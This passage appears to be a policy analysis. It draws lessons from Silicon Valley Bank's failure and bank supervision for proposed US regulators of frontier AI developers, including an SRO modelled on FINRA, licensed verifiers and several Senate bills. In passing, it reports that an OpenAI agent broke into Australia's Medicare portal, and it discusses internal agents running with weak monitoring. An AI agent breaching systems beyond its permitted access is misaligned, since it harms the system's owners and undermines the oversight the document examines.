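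Strictness also led the affected banks to lend less, including to businesses that were fairly likely to repay, and to cut staff and branches. But Granja and Leuz found that stricter supervision increased lending after the government abolished a separate supervisor for savings institutions, because it pushed banks to fix bad management. The effect on lending probably depends on whether the bank has time to improve or is already in a crisis.

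These studies measure attention and strictness. They don't show how much any one power, such as removing managers or capping growth, contributes.

### Different grades for the same bank

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same banks under the same rules. Differences between the banks therefore could not explain a consistent gap in ratings. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who sometimes reversed those downgrades at the next examination. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

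State supervisors are not always more lenient than federal ones. Gopalan and Granja (2024) found in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* that the two were equally strict about interest-rate risk in 2022. Other research has found that ratings also depend partly on the individual examiner in charge. This inconsistency is dangerous for depositors and also unfair to banks, because a bank's rating can restrict what it may do.

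### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, as customers deposited money they had raised. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its reported capital ratios left out most of the loss. It also gave up contracts that would have protected it against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

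The table draws on the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023.

| Date | At the bank | What Fed supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk | Rated its management satisfactory every year |
| May 2021 | Was growing very fast | Rated its liquidity "strong", based on work from the previous autumn |
| November 2021 | Had poor plans for meeting withdrawals | Issued six findings |
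| April–May 2022 | Changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model instead of reducing the risk | Issued three findings on governance and risk management |
| July 2022 | Failed its own liquidity stress test | Treated the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation |
| August 2022 | Was losing deposits | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Now expected its interest income to fall | Issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
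| February 2023 | Had large unrealised losses on its bonds | Briefed the Fed's board, naming SVB as an example of a bank with significant risks |

The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding but never delivered it. The draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed. Supervisors were also planning to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk but did not finish before it failed.

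On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Together these withdrawals would have been about 85% of the bank's deposits. The outflow on 9 March alone was more than 30 times the daily average at Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

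No supervisory order could have fixed the bank in those two days, but supervisors had many earlier chances to act. They could have sought a limit on SVB's growth in 2021, as the Fed had done at Wells Fargo, or an order to reduce its interest-rate risk while the losses were small. The bank might have contested either order, but it had repeatedly exceeded its own limits. In June 2021 the Fed approved SVB's purchase of another bank, Boston Private. Tarullo points out that banks often fix faults more diligently when they need approval for a merger.

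### Why supervisors did not act sooner

The Fed's review found that supervisors were too deliberative, tried to reach consensus and kept collecting evidence while the bank got worse. When a new and larger team took over in 2021, the bank's earlier good ratings made it harder to downgrade. Staff asked whether they could reasonably change a rating assigned only months earlier. Supervisors in San Francisco also usually sought agreement from the Fed's staff in Washington before changing a rating, even when they had the authority to act alone.

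Policy had changed too. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought the Fed's leaders would not support it. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew.

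Weaker rules also contributed. Under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. Supervisors might have had a clear violation to act on, or SVB might have changed its business to avoid one.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review, which partly blamed the lighter approach adopted before he took office. Michelle Bowman, who now has that job, commissioned an independent review. Some observers doubted that it would be apolitical (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Its initial findings, announced in September 2026, included deep cultural failures in Fed oversight (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Bowman said supervisors had known of SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed (EconoTimes,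 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). She also said the findings supported the changes she wanted in how supervisors report problems (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

Both reviews found that supervisors identified problems at SVB but failed to make the bank fix them, though each review also gave some support to the official behind it. The reviews differ more on how well supervisors understood the danger. The 2023 review concluded that they did not fully appreciate it, and Tarullo found no sign in the published documents that they grasped how much SVB could lose on its bonds. They may have known that the bank managed its risks badly without working out how much it could lose as a result.

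### Process and plain interest-rate risk

Industry critics think supervisors missed the danger because they spent too much time on procedures. Open Banker's *Good Intentions — Bad Results* criticizes "massive action plans" and calls the neglect of interest-rate risk in 2022 the biggest miss. American Banker's *If we had SLEMAC supervisors they might have saved Silicon Valley Bank* notes that none of the three large banks that failed in spring 2023 was on the FDIC's list of 39 problem banks at the end of 2022.

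Gopalan and Granja used confidential ratings from across the industry to test whether supervisors noticed banks' exposure to rising interest rates. Before the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, supervisors lowered the market-risk rating of about 6% of the banks they examined, regardless of how exposed those banks were. Afterwards, they downgraded about 16% of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8% of the least exposed fifth. Supervisors noticed the risk, but only after most banks had disclosed large losses on their bonds.

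Supervisors were not measurably more likely to downgrade banks that depended heavily on uninsured deposits. Until Silicon Valley Bank failed, they also largely overlooked losses on bonds that banks said they would hold to maturity.

Banks reduced their holdings of long-term bonds after a downgrade. But Gopalan and Granja estimate that starting the downgrades about six months earlier would have reduced unrealised losses by only $9.44 billion, about 1% of the main capital of the additional banks that supervisors would have downgraded. Supervisors would have needed stronger measures to reduce the losses substantially.

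Tarullo accepts part of the industry's criticism. At SVB, he writes, supervisors concentrated almost entirely on how the bank managed its liquidity and neglected the liquidity it actually had. But he calls the current policy of addressing only material financial risks "badly misguided". A bad process can leave a bank with a risk that its capital ratio doesn't show.

SVB's procedures were bad, and examiners should have treated that as a reason to check the bank's numbers. Its bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their value by roughly 6%. An examiner could have estimated the loss in a few minutes by multiplying that percentage by the size of the portfolio.

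### Tarullo's reassessment

Tarullo led the Fed's work on bank supervision from 2009 to 2017, so he has reason to defend it. He concludes that supervision usually works fairly well but will sometimes fail badly, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

One reason is political, since hardly anyone wants banks to lend less in good times. When supervisors proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after large losses on such loans.

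Outsiders mostly hear about supervisors who are too strict. A bank can complain about a harsh examiner to the agency's leaders or a friendly member of Congress. If an examiner is too lenient, the public may learn of it only when the bank fails.

Tarullo argues that long checklists can lead examiners to produce petty findings and miss an unusual danger. Agency leaders can't watch every examiner, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who skips an item risks a reprimand, while one who raises a concern that isn't on the list risks having superiors dismiss it. Supervisors told Tarullo that they thought their bank was unlikely to fail, but that ignoring their superiors' priorities could hurt their careers immediately.

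This fits SVB well, but the evidence is limited. Tarullo relies partly on conversations with supervisors, and the published reports contain little about their internal discussions. He also warns that studying failures leaves out the banks that supervisors saved, and that a reasonable decision can look foolish once a bank has collapsed.

He thinks small reforms won't be enough and suggests that agencies use AI to search banks' data for dangers. Human supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to document any decision to overrule them. An AI system has no career that an unpopular warning could harm. The written record might do as much good as the AI, because it would later show who had chosen not to act.

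### Material and cultural capture

A supervisor is "captured" when it comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Material capture works through rewards, such as a well-paid job at a bank. Cultural capture happens when supervisors adopt the bankers' outlook, perhaps from admiring them or spending every day with them.

There is less evidence than people often assume that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied supervisors' careers and concluded that banks hire them mainly for their expertise, particularly when enforcement is strict. Knowing difficult rules well may therefore make a supervisor more employable. Agarwal and his co-authors also found no sign that the hope of industry jobs explained state supervisors' leniency.

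Cultural capture is harder to measure. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One said capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job. The interviews can't show how much deference changed supervisors' decisions, but they describe supervisors who knew about problems and hesitated to pursue them.

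The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank found no unethical behaviour by supervisors. They may have failed to act because they wanted consensus and expected little support from their superiors, not because of regulatory capture.

### Remedies for capture

**Rotation** gives a bank new supervisors before the old ones grow too comfortable. When the team at Silicon Valley Bank changed, the new supervisors found serious liquidity problems within months, after years of good ratings, but they also needed time to learn about a bank that was growing quickly. Rotation may not produce fresh judgement unless old ratings expire when a new team arrives.

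**Cooling-off periods** delay moves into industry. American law bars a senior examiner who worked on a bank for at least two months of their last year in government from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving. The rule removes the most obvious temptation but does not address deference among examiners who never plan to leave. The research on supervisors' careers also suggests the benefit may be small.

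**Reviews across several banks** let supervisors compare firms and make it harder for one team to excuse its own bank. After 2008 the Fed created a committee for the largest banks that brings together their supervisory teams, economists and market specialists. Tarullo thinks the committee helps people raise concerns informally, but staff told him the system had become rigid. A planned review of liquidity at several banks seems to have delayed action at SVB, because supervisors wanted to wait for its results. In April 2026 the Fed began requiring specific approval for every review that covers several banks.

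When agencies overlap, a second examiner may catch problems that the first excused. The alternating federal and state examinations show that this can matter. But both the Fed and California's regulator supervised SVB, and neither prevented its failure. Two agencies can each wait for the other to act, and both may misjudge a risk in the same way.

Since 1991 the law has also required an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. These reviews make supervisors' mistakes harder to hide, but they come too late to save the bank. After SVB failed, the Government Accountability Office recommended clearer procedures for escalation. Deadlines for escalation would address the supervisory failure at SVB more directly than rules about supervisors' next jobs.

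### Escalation at an AI developer

SVB failed 16 months after supervisors issued their six liquidity findings. A frontier developer could release several models in that time. If an AI supervisor found that a developer's internal agents had open internet access and weak monitoring, it could repeat the Fed's mistake by continuing to write findings while the developer deployed more agents.

The supervisor could set a date for the repair when it first reported the fault. If the developer missed the date, officials would have to restrict the agents or record why they chose not to and who decided. They would still have discretion but could not postpone the decision indefinitely to gather more evidence.

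Faster escalation would not be enough for every danger. An employee or hacker could copy a model's weights in less time than it took SVB's depositors to withdraw their money. After SVB failed, officials limited the damage by guaranteeing its uninsured deposits and offering emergency loans to other banks. They would have no similar way to undo a theft of weights. An AI supervisor would have to require good security before training began and give staff on duty the authority to stop an unsafe activity without waiting for a committee.

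The Fable 5 shutdown showed that American officials can act against an AI developer within days. Their problem in that case was a lack of clear standards, not delay.

An AI supervisor would also need enough staff. The savings institutions of the 1980s took more risks when their examiners left, even though the law had not changed. The American government's AI testing office was tiny in November 2026, and losing a few experts could leave it unable to judge a developer's claims. AI tools could help with the workload, as Tarullo suggests for banking, but a supervisor that relied on a developer's own model to inspect that developer would have a conflict of interest.

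### A handful of very rich developers

Regulatory capture would probably be worse in AI than in banking. A bank examiner who annoys one bank can look for work at thousands of others, while an AI specialist has only a few frontier developers to turn to. Those developers may offer shares worth far more than a government salary. Even if employers still want to hire rigorous officials, some officials may hesitate to antagonize one of the few companies that could hire them.

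Cultural capture may be the bigger danger in AI evaluation, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at the same companies, know each other and share beliefs about how fast AI should advance. Rotating examiners would help less than in banking, because they would move between a few developers that might all be making the same mistake. Politicians could also resist restricting a developer they saw as essential to economic growth or national security.

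The small number of AI companies has some advantages. A supervisor could afford a large team for each one, and journalists could follow them more easily than they could follow thousands of banks. Competitors might report each other's failings, though they would have commercial motives. Victims outside the company can also complain, as the Australian government did after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but only if they learn what happened.

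An AI supervisor could ban its staff from owning shares in AI developers and pay them during a cooling-off period. It could also recruit some examiners from fields such as computer security and aviation safety. These examiners would know less about training models at first, but they would be less likely to assume a practice was safe just because every frontier developer did it.

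## Proposals to give AI oversight the powers of a supervisor

Most American proposals for AI oversight would let some authority keep a dangerous model off the market. Hardly any mention limiting a developer's growth or removing its managers. Some would give the power to block a model to public officials, others to an industry body or to private testers with a government licence. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

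### A public supervisor

Wills's proposal is the closest to bank supervision. The legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public officials would both inspect the developer and decide how to respond.

Wills expects them to start gently, by collecting regular reports on safety measures and test results and passing good practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger a release to give safety-critical institutions time to prepare for a new ability before everyone could use it.

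His summary leaves open who would pay for this and who would hear appeals. The money could come from fees, as it does in banking, where the OCC charges banks and does not depend on Congress for an annual budget. Pay would still be a problem. Wills thinks government can attract people by offering them public service and real decisions to make, but Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

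Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposes a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission could investigate developers, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would review its rules and penalties, and probably its emergency orders. He is undecided about whether it should license developers or charge them for its costs.

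Sunstein calls these notes preliminary, and recent Supreme Court decisions raise problems for two of them. The right to a jury could prevent the commission from imposing some penalties itself. He also accepts that Congress probably can't protect the commission's members from dismissal. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss them without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

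### How FINRA differs from a bank supervisor

Several prominent proposals model AI oversight on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, rather than on bank supervisors. FINRA is a private non-profit. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), industry fees support its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it.

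| | FINRA | Federal bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A private board | Officials whom the president appoints |
| Main concern | How brokers treat customers and behave in markets | Whether banks are sound |
| Usual ground for action | A broken rule, including a broad rule on ethical conduct | A broken rule, or an unsafe or unsound practice |
| Stop | Orders against fraud and certain other violations | Orders against any unsafe or unsound practice |
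| Limit | Can stop some brokers expanding when their capital runs low | Can also cap a bank with plenty of capital but serious faults |
| Remove | Can bar people from the brokerage industry | Can bar people from banking |
| Close | Can expel a firm, but does not take it over | Can close a bank and hand it to the FDIC |
| Appeals | Inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court | Inside the agency, then to a federal court |

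FINRA can change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also often uses its power over individuals, barring more than a hundred people in a typical year.

But copying FINRA would lose much of what makes bank supervision useful for a new technology, because a bank supervisor can object to a reckless practice that nobody thought to prohibit. FINRA can mostly punish firms only for breaking a rule, so an AI version might have to write a rule against running unmonitored agents before it could punish a developer for doing so. It could adopt a general ban on unsafe practices, much as FINRA has a general rule on ethics, but its members would have to accept the ban.

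FINRA also has no equivalent of the FDIC. If a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing, a court can appoint a trustee to return them. That process includes no method for securing a dangerous model or keeping a hospital's AI running.

### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

Thomas has published the most detailed design, which would require every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The SRO's examiners would be separate from the staff who design its tests, and would check a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a developer used only internally would also have to pass safety tests.

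A developer could take a disputed finding to the SRO's board, then to a government supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose mild sanctions, such as extra tests, and leave serious ones to the supervisor, including large fines and the suspension of a model already in use. In his April article, Thomas had proposed that the SRO itself could suspend a model and, in extreme cases, bar a developer from operating.

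The July design also tries to keep the developers from running their own regulator:

- Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups.
- The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate.
- A charge on companies that provide computing power would pay for the SRO. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so the SRO would depend less on any single developer.

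Thomas would turn the government's AI testing office into the supervisor. The office would stay in the Commerce Department but leave NIST, which sets standards and doesn't regulate. He acknowledges that Commerce traditionally promotes industry, but he thinks any agency will now follow the president's politics.

Google published its own framework in June 2026 and called its version of FINRA a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed a similar standards body. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Review would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

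Industry would fund the body Hassabis proposed, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design its tests. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Their support is useful, though it may partly reflect how little had been settled about enforcement. Thomas complains that the SRO proposals did not describe who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that disputed or defied a decision.

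Bloomberg reported in the same article that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about hacking would help set its standards, along with the AI companies. The plan did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to oversee a body like FINRA, but it has little of the expertise or secure equipment needed to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

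In August the administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO), but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. As far as the public record shows, the president has not signed the order. The accord he signed with developers in September and the joint commitment in October were both voluntary.

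An executive order would probably not have been enough anyway. Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the SRO's rules binding. He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

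### Licensed private verifiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group quickly objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For frontier models, the draft mainly proposes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private testers that the government licenses.

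Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea, explains the draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The government's AI testing office would define acceptable risk with help from other officials and outside experts. Verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the office at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

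A developer would therefore be able to argue its case to a judge before losing the right to release a model. A bank supervisor can act faster because it can issue a temporary order first and defend it in court afterwards. The House design would also make the verifier's report important evidence, so the developer would have a strong reason to want a lenient verifier.

Hadfield's main argument for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. She expects a market for verification to attract money and talent to that problem. Government contracts could also pay for research, but competing firms might try more approaches than one small office.

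Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a bill in July. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. The verifiers would assess only "very large" developers, meaning those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Smaller frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.

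The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to carry too much catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had reported the problem, recommended an adequate repair and been ignored. The threat of revocation is a sensible way to discourage lenient testing, but if it took a catastrophe to prove a verifier wrong, the loss of its licence would be minor compared with the harm.

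The bill's definition of acceptable risk is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were worth $50 billion. A bank examiner would probably call a practice with that kind of risk unsafe however profitable it was.

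The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

### Compulsory testing before release

Other bills would have the government do the testing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced one in September 2025 with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour and would fine companies that refused to comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part. The department would also have to study ways to control superintelligent AI, including nationalisation.

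In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a milder bill, which PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists as S. 5061. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. If the developer didn't, the attorney general would give it a week to withdraw the model and hand over access. If it still didn't comply, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

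The minimum fine would hardly matter to a large developer. The more basic weakness is that the bill punishes a developer for not showing the NSA its model but lets it ignore the guidance the agency sends after testing. The NSA would also have to guard copies of every leading developer's weights against theft.

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

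That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, so it is unclear whether a majority supported the bill. Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

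On 7 October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed six principles for legislation on catastrophic and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The record of self-regulation

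Critics of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI point to what happened when financial firms helped supervise themselves. Graham Steele made this objection for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026, drawing on past financial crises. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

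From 2004, the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. By the end of September 2008, Lehman had failed, Bear Stearns had been forced into a sale, Merrill Lynch had agreed to one, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman closed the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work. This is the clearest warning about voluntary arrangements, and a reason to worry about plans to make AI testing voluntary first and compulsory later. It is weak evidence against self-regulatory organisations, because government officials ran the programme.

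A closer example is FINRA's predecessor, the self-regulator for dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 economists found that these dealers avoided quoting many prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The self-regulator had not stopped this. After an enforcement case in 1996, the SEC required it to have more public members on its board.

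Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA is asking the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board again. An AI SRO could start with a strongly independent board and lose that independence the same way once public attention faded. Congress could prevent this by writing the independent majority into statute, so that the SRO's supervisor could not waive it.

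Paying for tests creates a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, compares developers that fund their own evaluators with companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before 2008. It proposes letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe". That division seems sound, because a developer that buys computers for a test centre has less influence over the result than one that helps decide what counts as passing.

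Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least move their influence into a public process. Developers would also want the SRO to catch their competitors' violations. But this rivalry would not help if they all wanted to skip the same precaution. An SRO with a dozen members would need a supervisor willing to overrule them, and a president who would appoint a weak supervisor could also leave a weak SRO alone.

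### Whether a private body may hold the power

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, takes the argument for delegating power to private experts seriously but calls it incomplete in his abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The argument is that the government knows less about AI than the developers do, its rules change slowly, and other countries might trust an independent tester more than an American agency. Frazier thinks advocates may overlook both the repeated failures of audited self-regulation and the constitutional barriers to it.

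The main barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency stays in charge. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the law empowering horse racing's self-regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the self-regulator's rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Thomas therefore wants the AI supervisor to have the power to write rules itself, within limits that stop it from taking over the SRO's job.

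Punishment raises the same issue. In 2024 another appeals court objected that FINRA could expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a trial court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. In *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, concludes that a private AI body could test models and recommend action, but that government should review serious sanctions before they take effect.

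That rule would protect developers but could make an SRO too slow. If its testers discovered that a model was attacking real computers, they could not wait months for a government review, so the statute would need to let the public supervisor issue an immediate temporary order at the SRO's request. For the most urgent decisions, an SRO would then do much the same job as an evaluator that reports to a regulator.

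### Rules that favour established developers

Existing developers could write an SRO's rules to keep out new competitors. Thomas thinks this risk is smaller than among brokers, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model can afford safety tests. New companies and their investors could also object during public comment on a rule.

Companies that sell access to closed models could also exclude competitors by requiring safeguards that no open-weight model can meet, and it would be hard to tell whether their motive was safety or sales. Thomas's July design would give the government, not the SRO, control over the membership threshold and the rules for open-weight models. Hoefer would go further and have any compulsory SRO expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

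Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. The American company running an open-weight model would be responsible for it. These rules would cover most businesses but not someone who downloaded a model at home.

### Relying on courts instead

Another option is to let victims sue instead of creating a new supervisor. Laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime already apply to AI companies. Courts act on provable harm, so they are less likely to block a useful model because of a danger that never appears. The president also can't dismiss a judge for ruling against a friendly company. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down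 On AI Harms*.

This approach would work best for fairly common harms, such as bad medical advice, where the developer could afford to pay for each case. It would work much worse for a catastrophe. Thomas points out that developers would discount any damages beyond their total assets, because bankruptcy would limit what they paid. Insurance would not cover much of the difference. He notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million per policy, less than airlines buy for a single aircraft.

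Some lawyers would let courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that developers paid before a disaster happened. Someone would still have to define a near miss and detect each one. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal became known because the company searched its own records and told the Australian government. A developer that expected a huge penalty for each discovery might search less carefully, unless a supervisor could do the searching instead.

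California's SB 813 would combine liability with private verification by giving developers legal benefits if a licensed organisation approved their models. Participation would be voluntary, so the developers that most need checking could stay out.

### What each proposal would let an authority do

Nearly all these proposals include the power to stop a release. None describes a limit on growth like Wells Fargo's asset cap. If an authority's only strong power was to block a model, it might have little to use against a developer that kept ignoring a security problem between releases. Wills's supervisor could threaten to take away the developer's licence, but that penalty would often be so severe that no one would believe the threat.

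In the table, "not mentioned" means neither the proposal nor the published account of it covers the power. The row for the Great American AI Act is based on Hadfield's account, and the rows for the Hassabis and Bessent plans and the September draft are based on press and think-tank reports.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Stop | Limit | Remove | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills's public supervisor | Public officials | Delay a release or require changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Revoke the developer's licence |
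| Sunstein's commission | Five commissioners | Emergency orders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Licensing left open |
| Thomas's SRO, April 2026 | The SRO, under a government agency | Suspend a model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Bar a developer from operating |
| Thomas's SRO, July 2026 | A government supervisor, in serious cases | Suspend a model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though safety officers might need a licence | Not mentioned |
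| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under government oversight | Make review a condition of US release, after a voluntary period | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bessent plan | A regulator that reports to the SEC | Not settled | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | A court, at an attorney general's request | Block a release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
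| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Energy Department | Bar the release of a model whose developer refuses testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nationalisation among the options for study |
| Warner's July 2026 bill | Attorney general | Fine a developer that releases a model without giving the NSA access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Senate negotiators' September 2026 draft | Federal government | Block an unsafe model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
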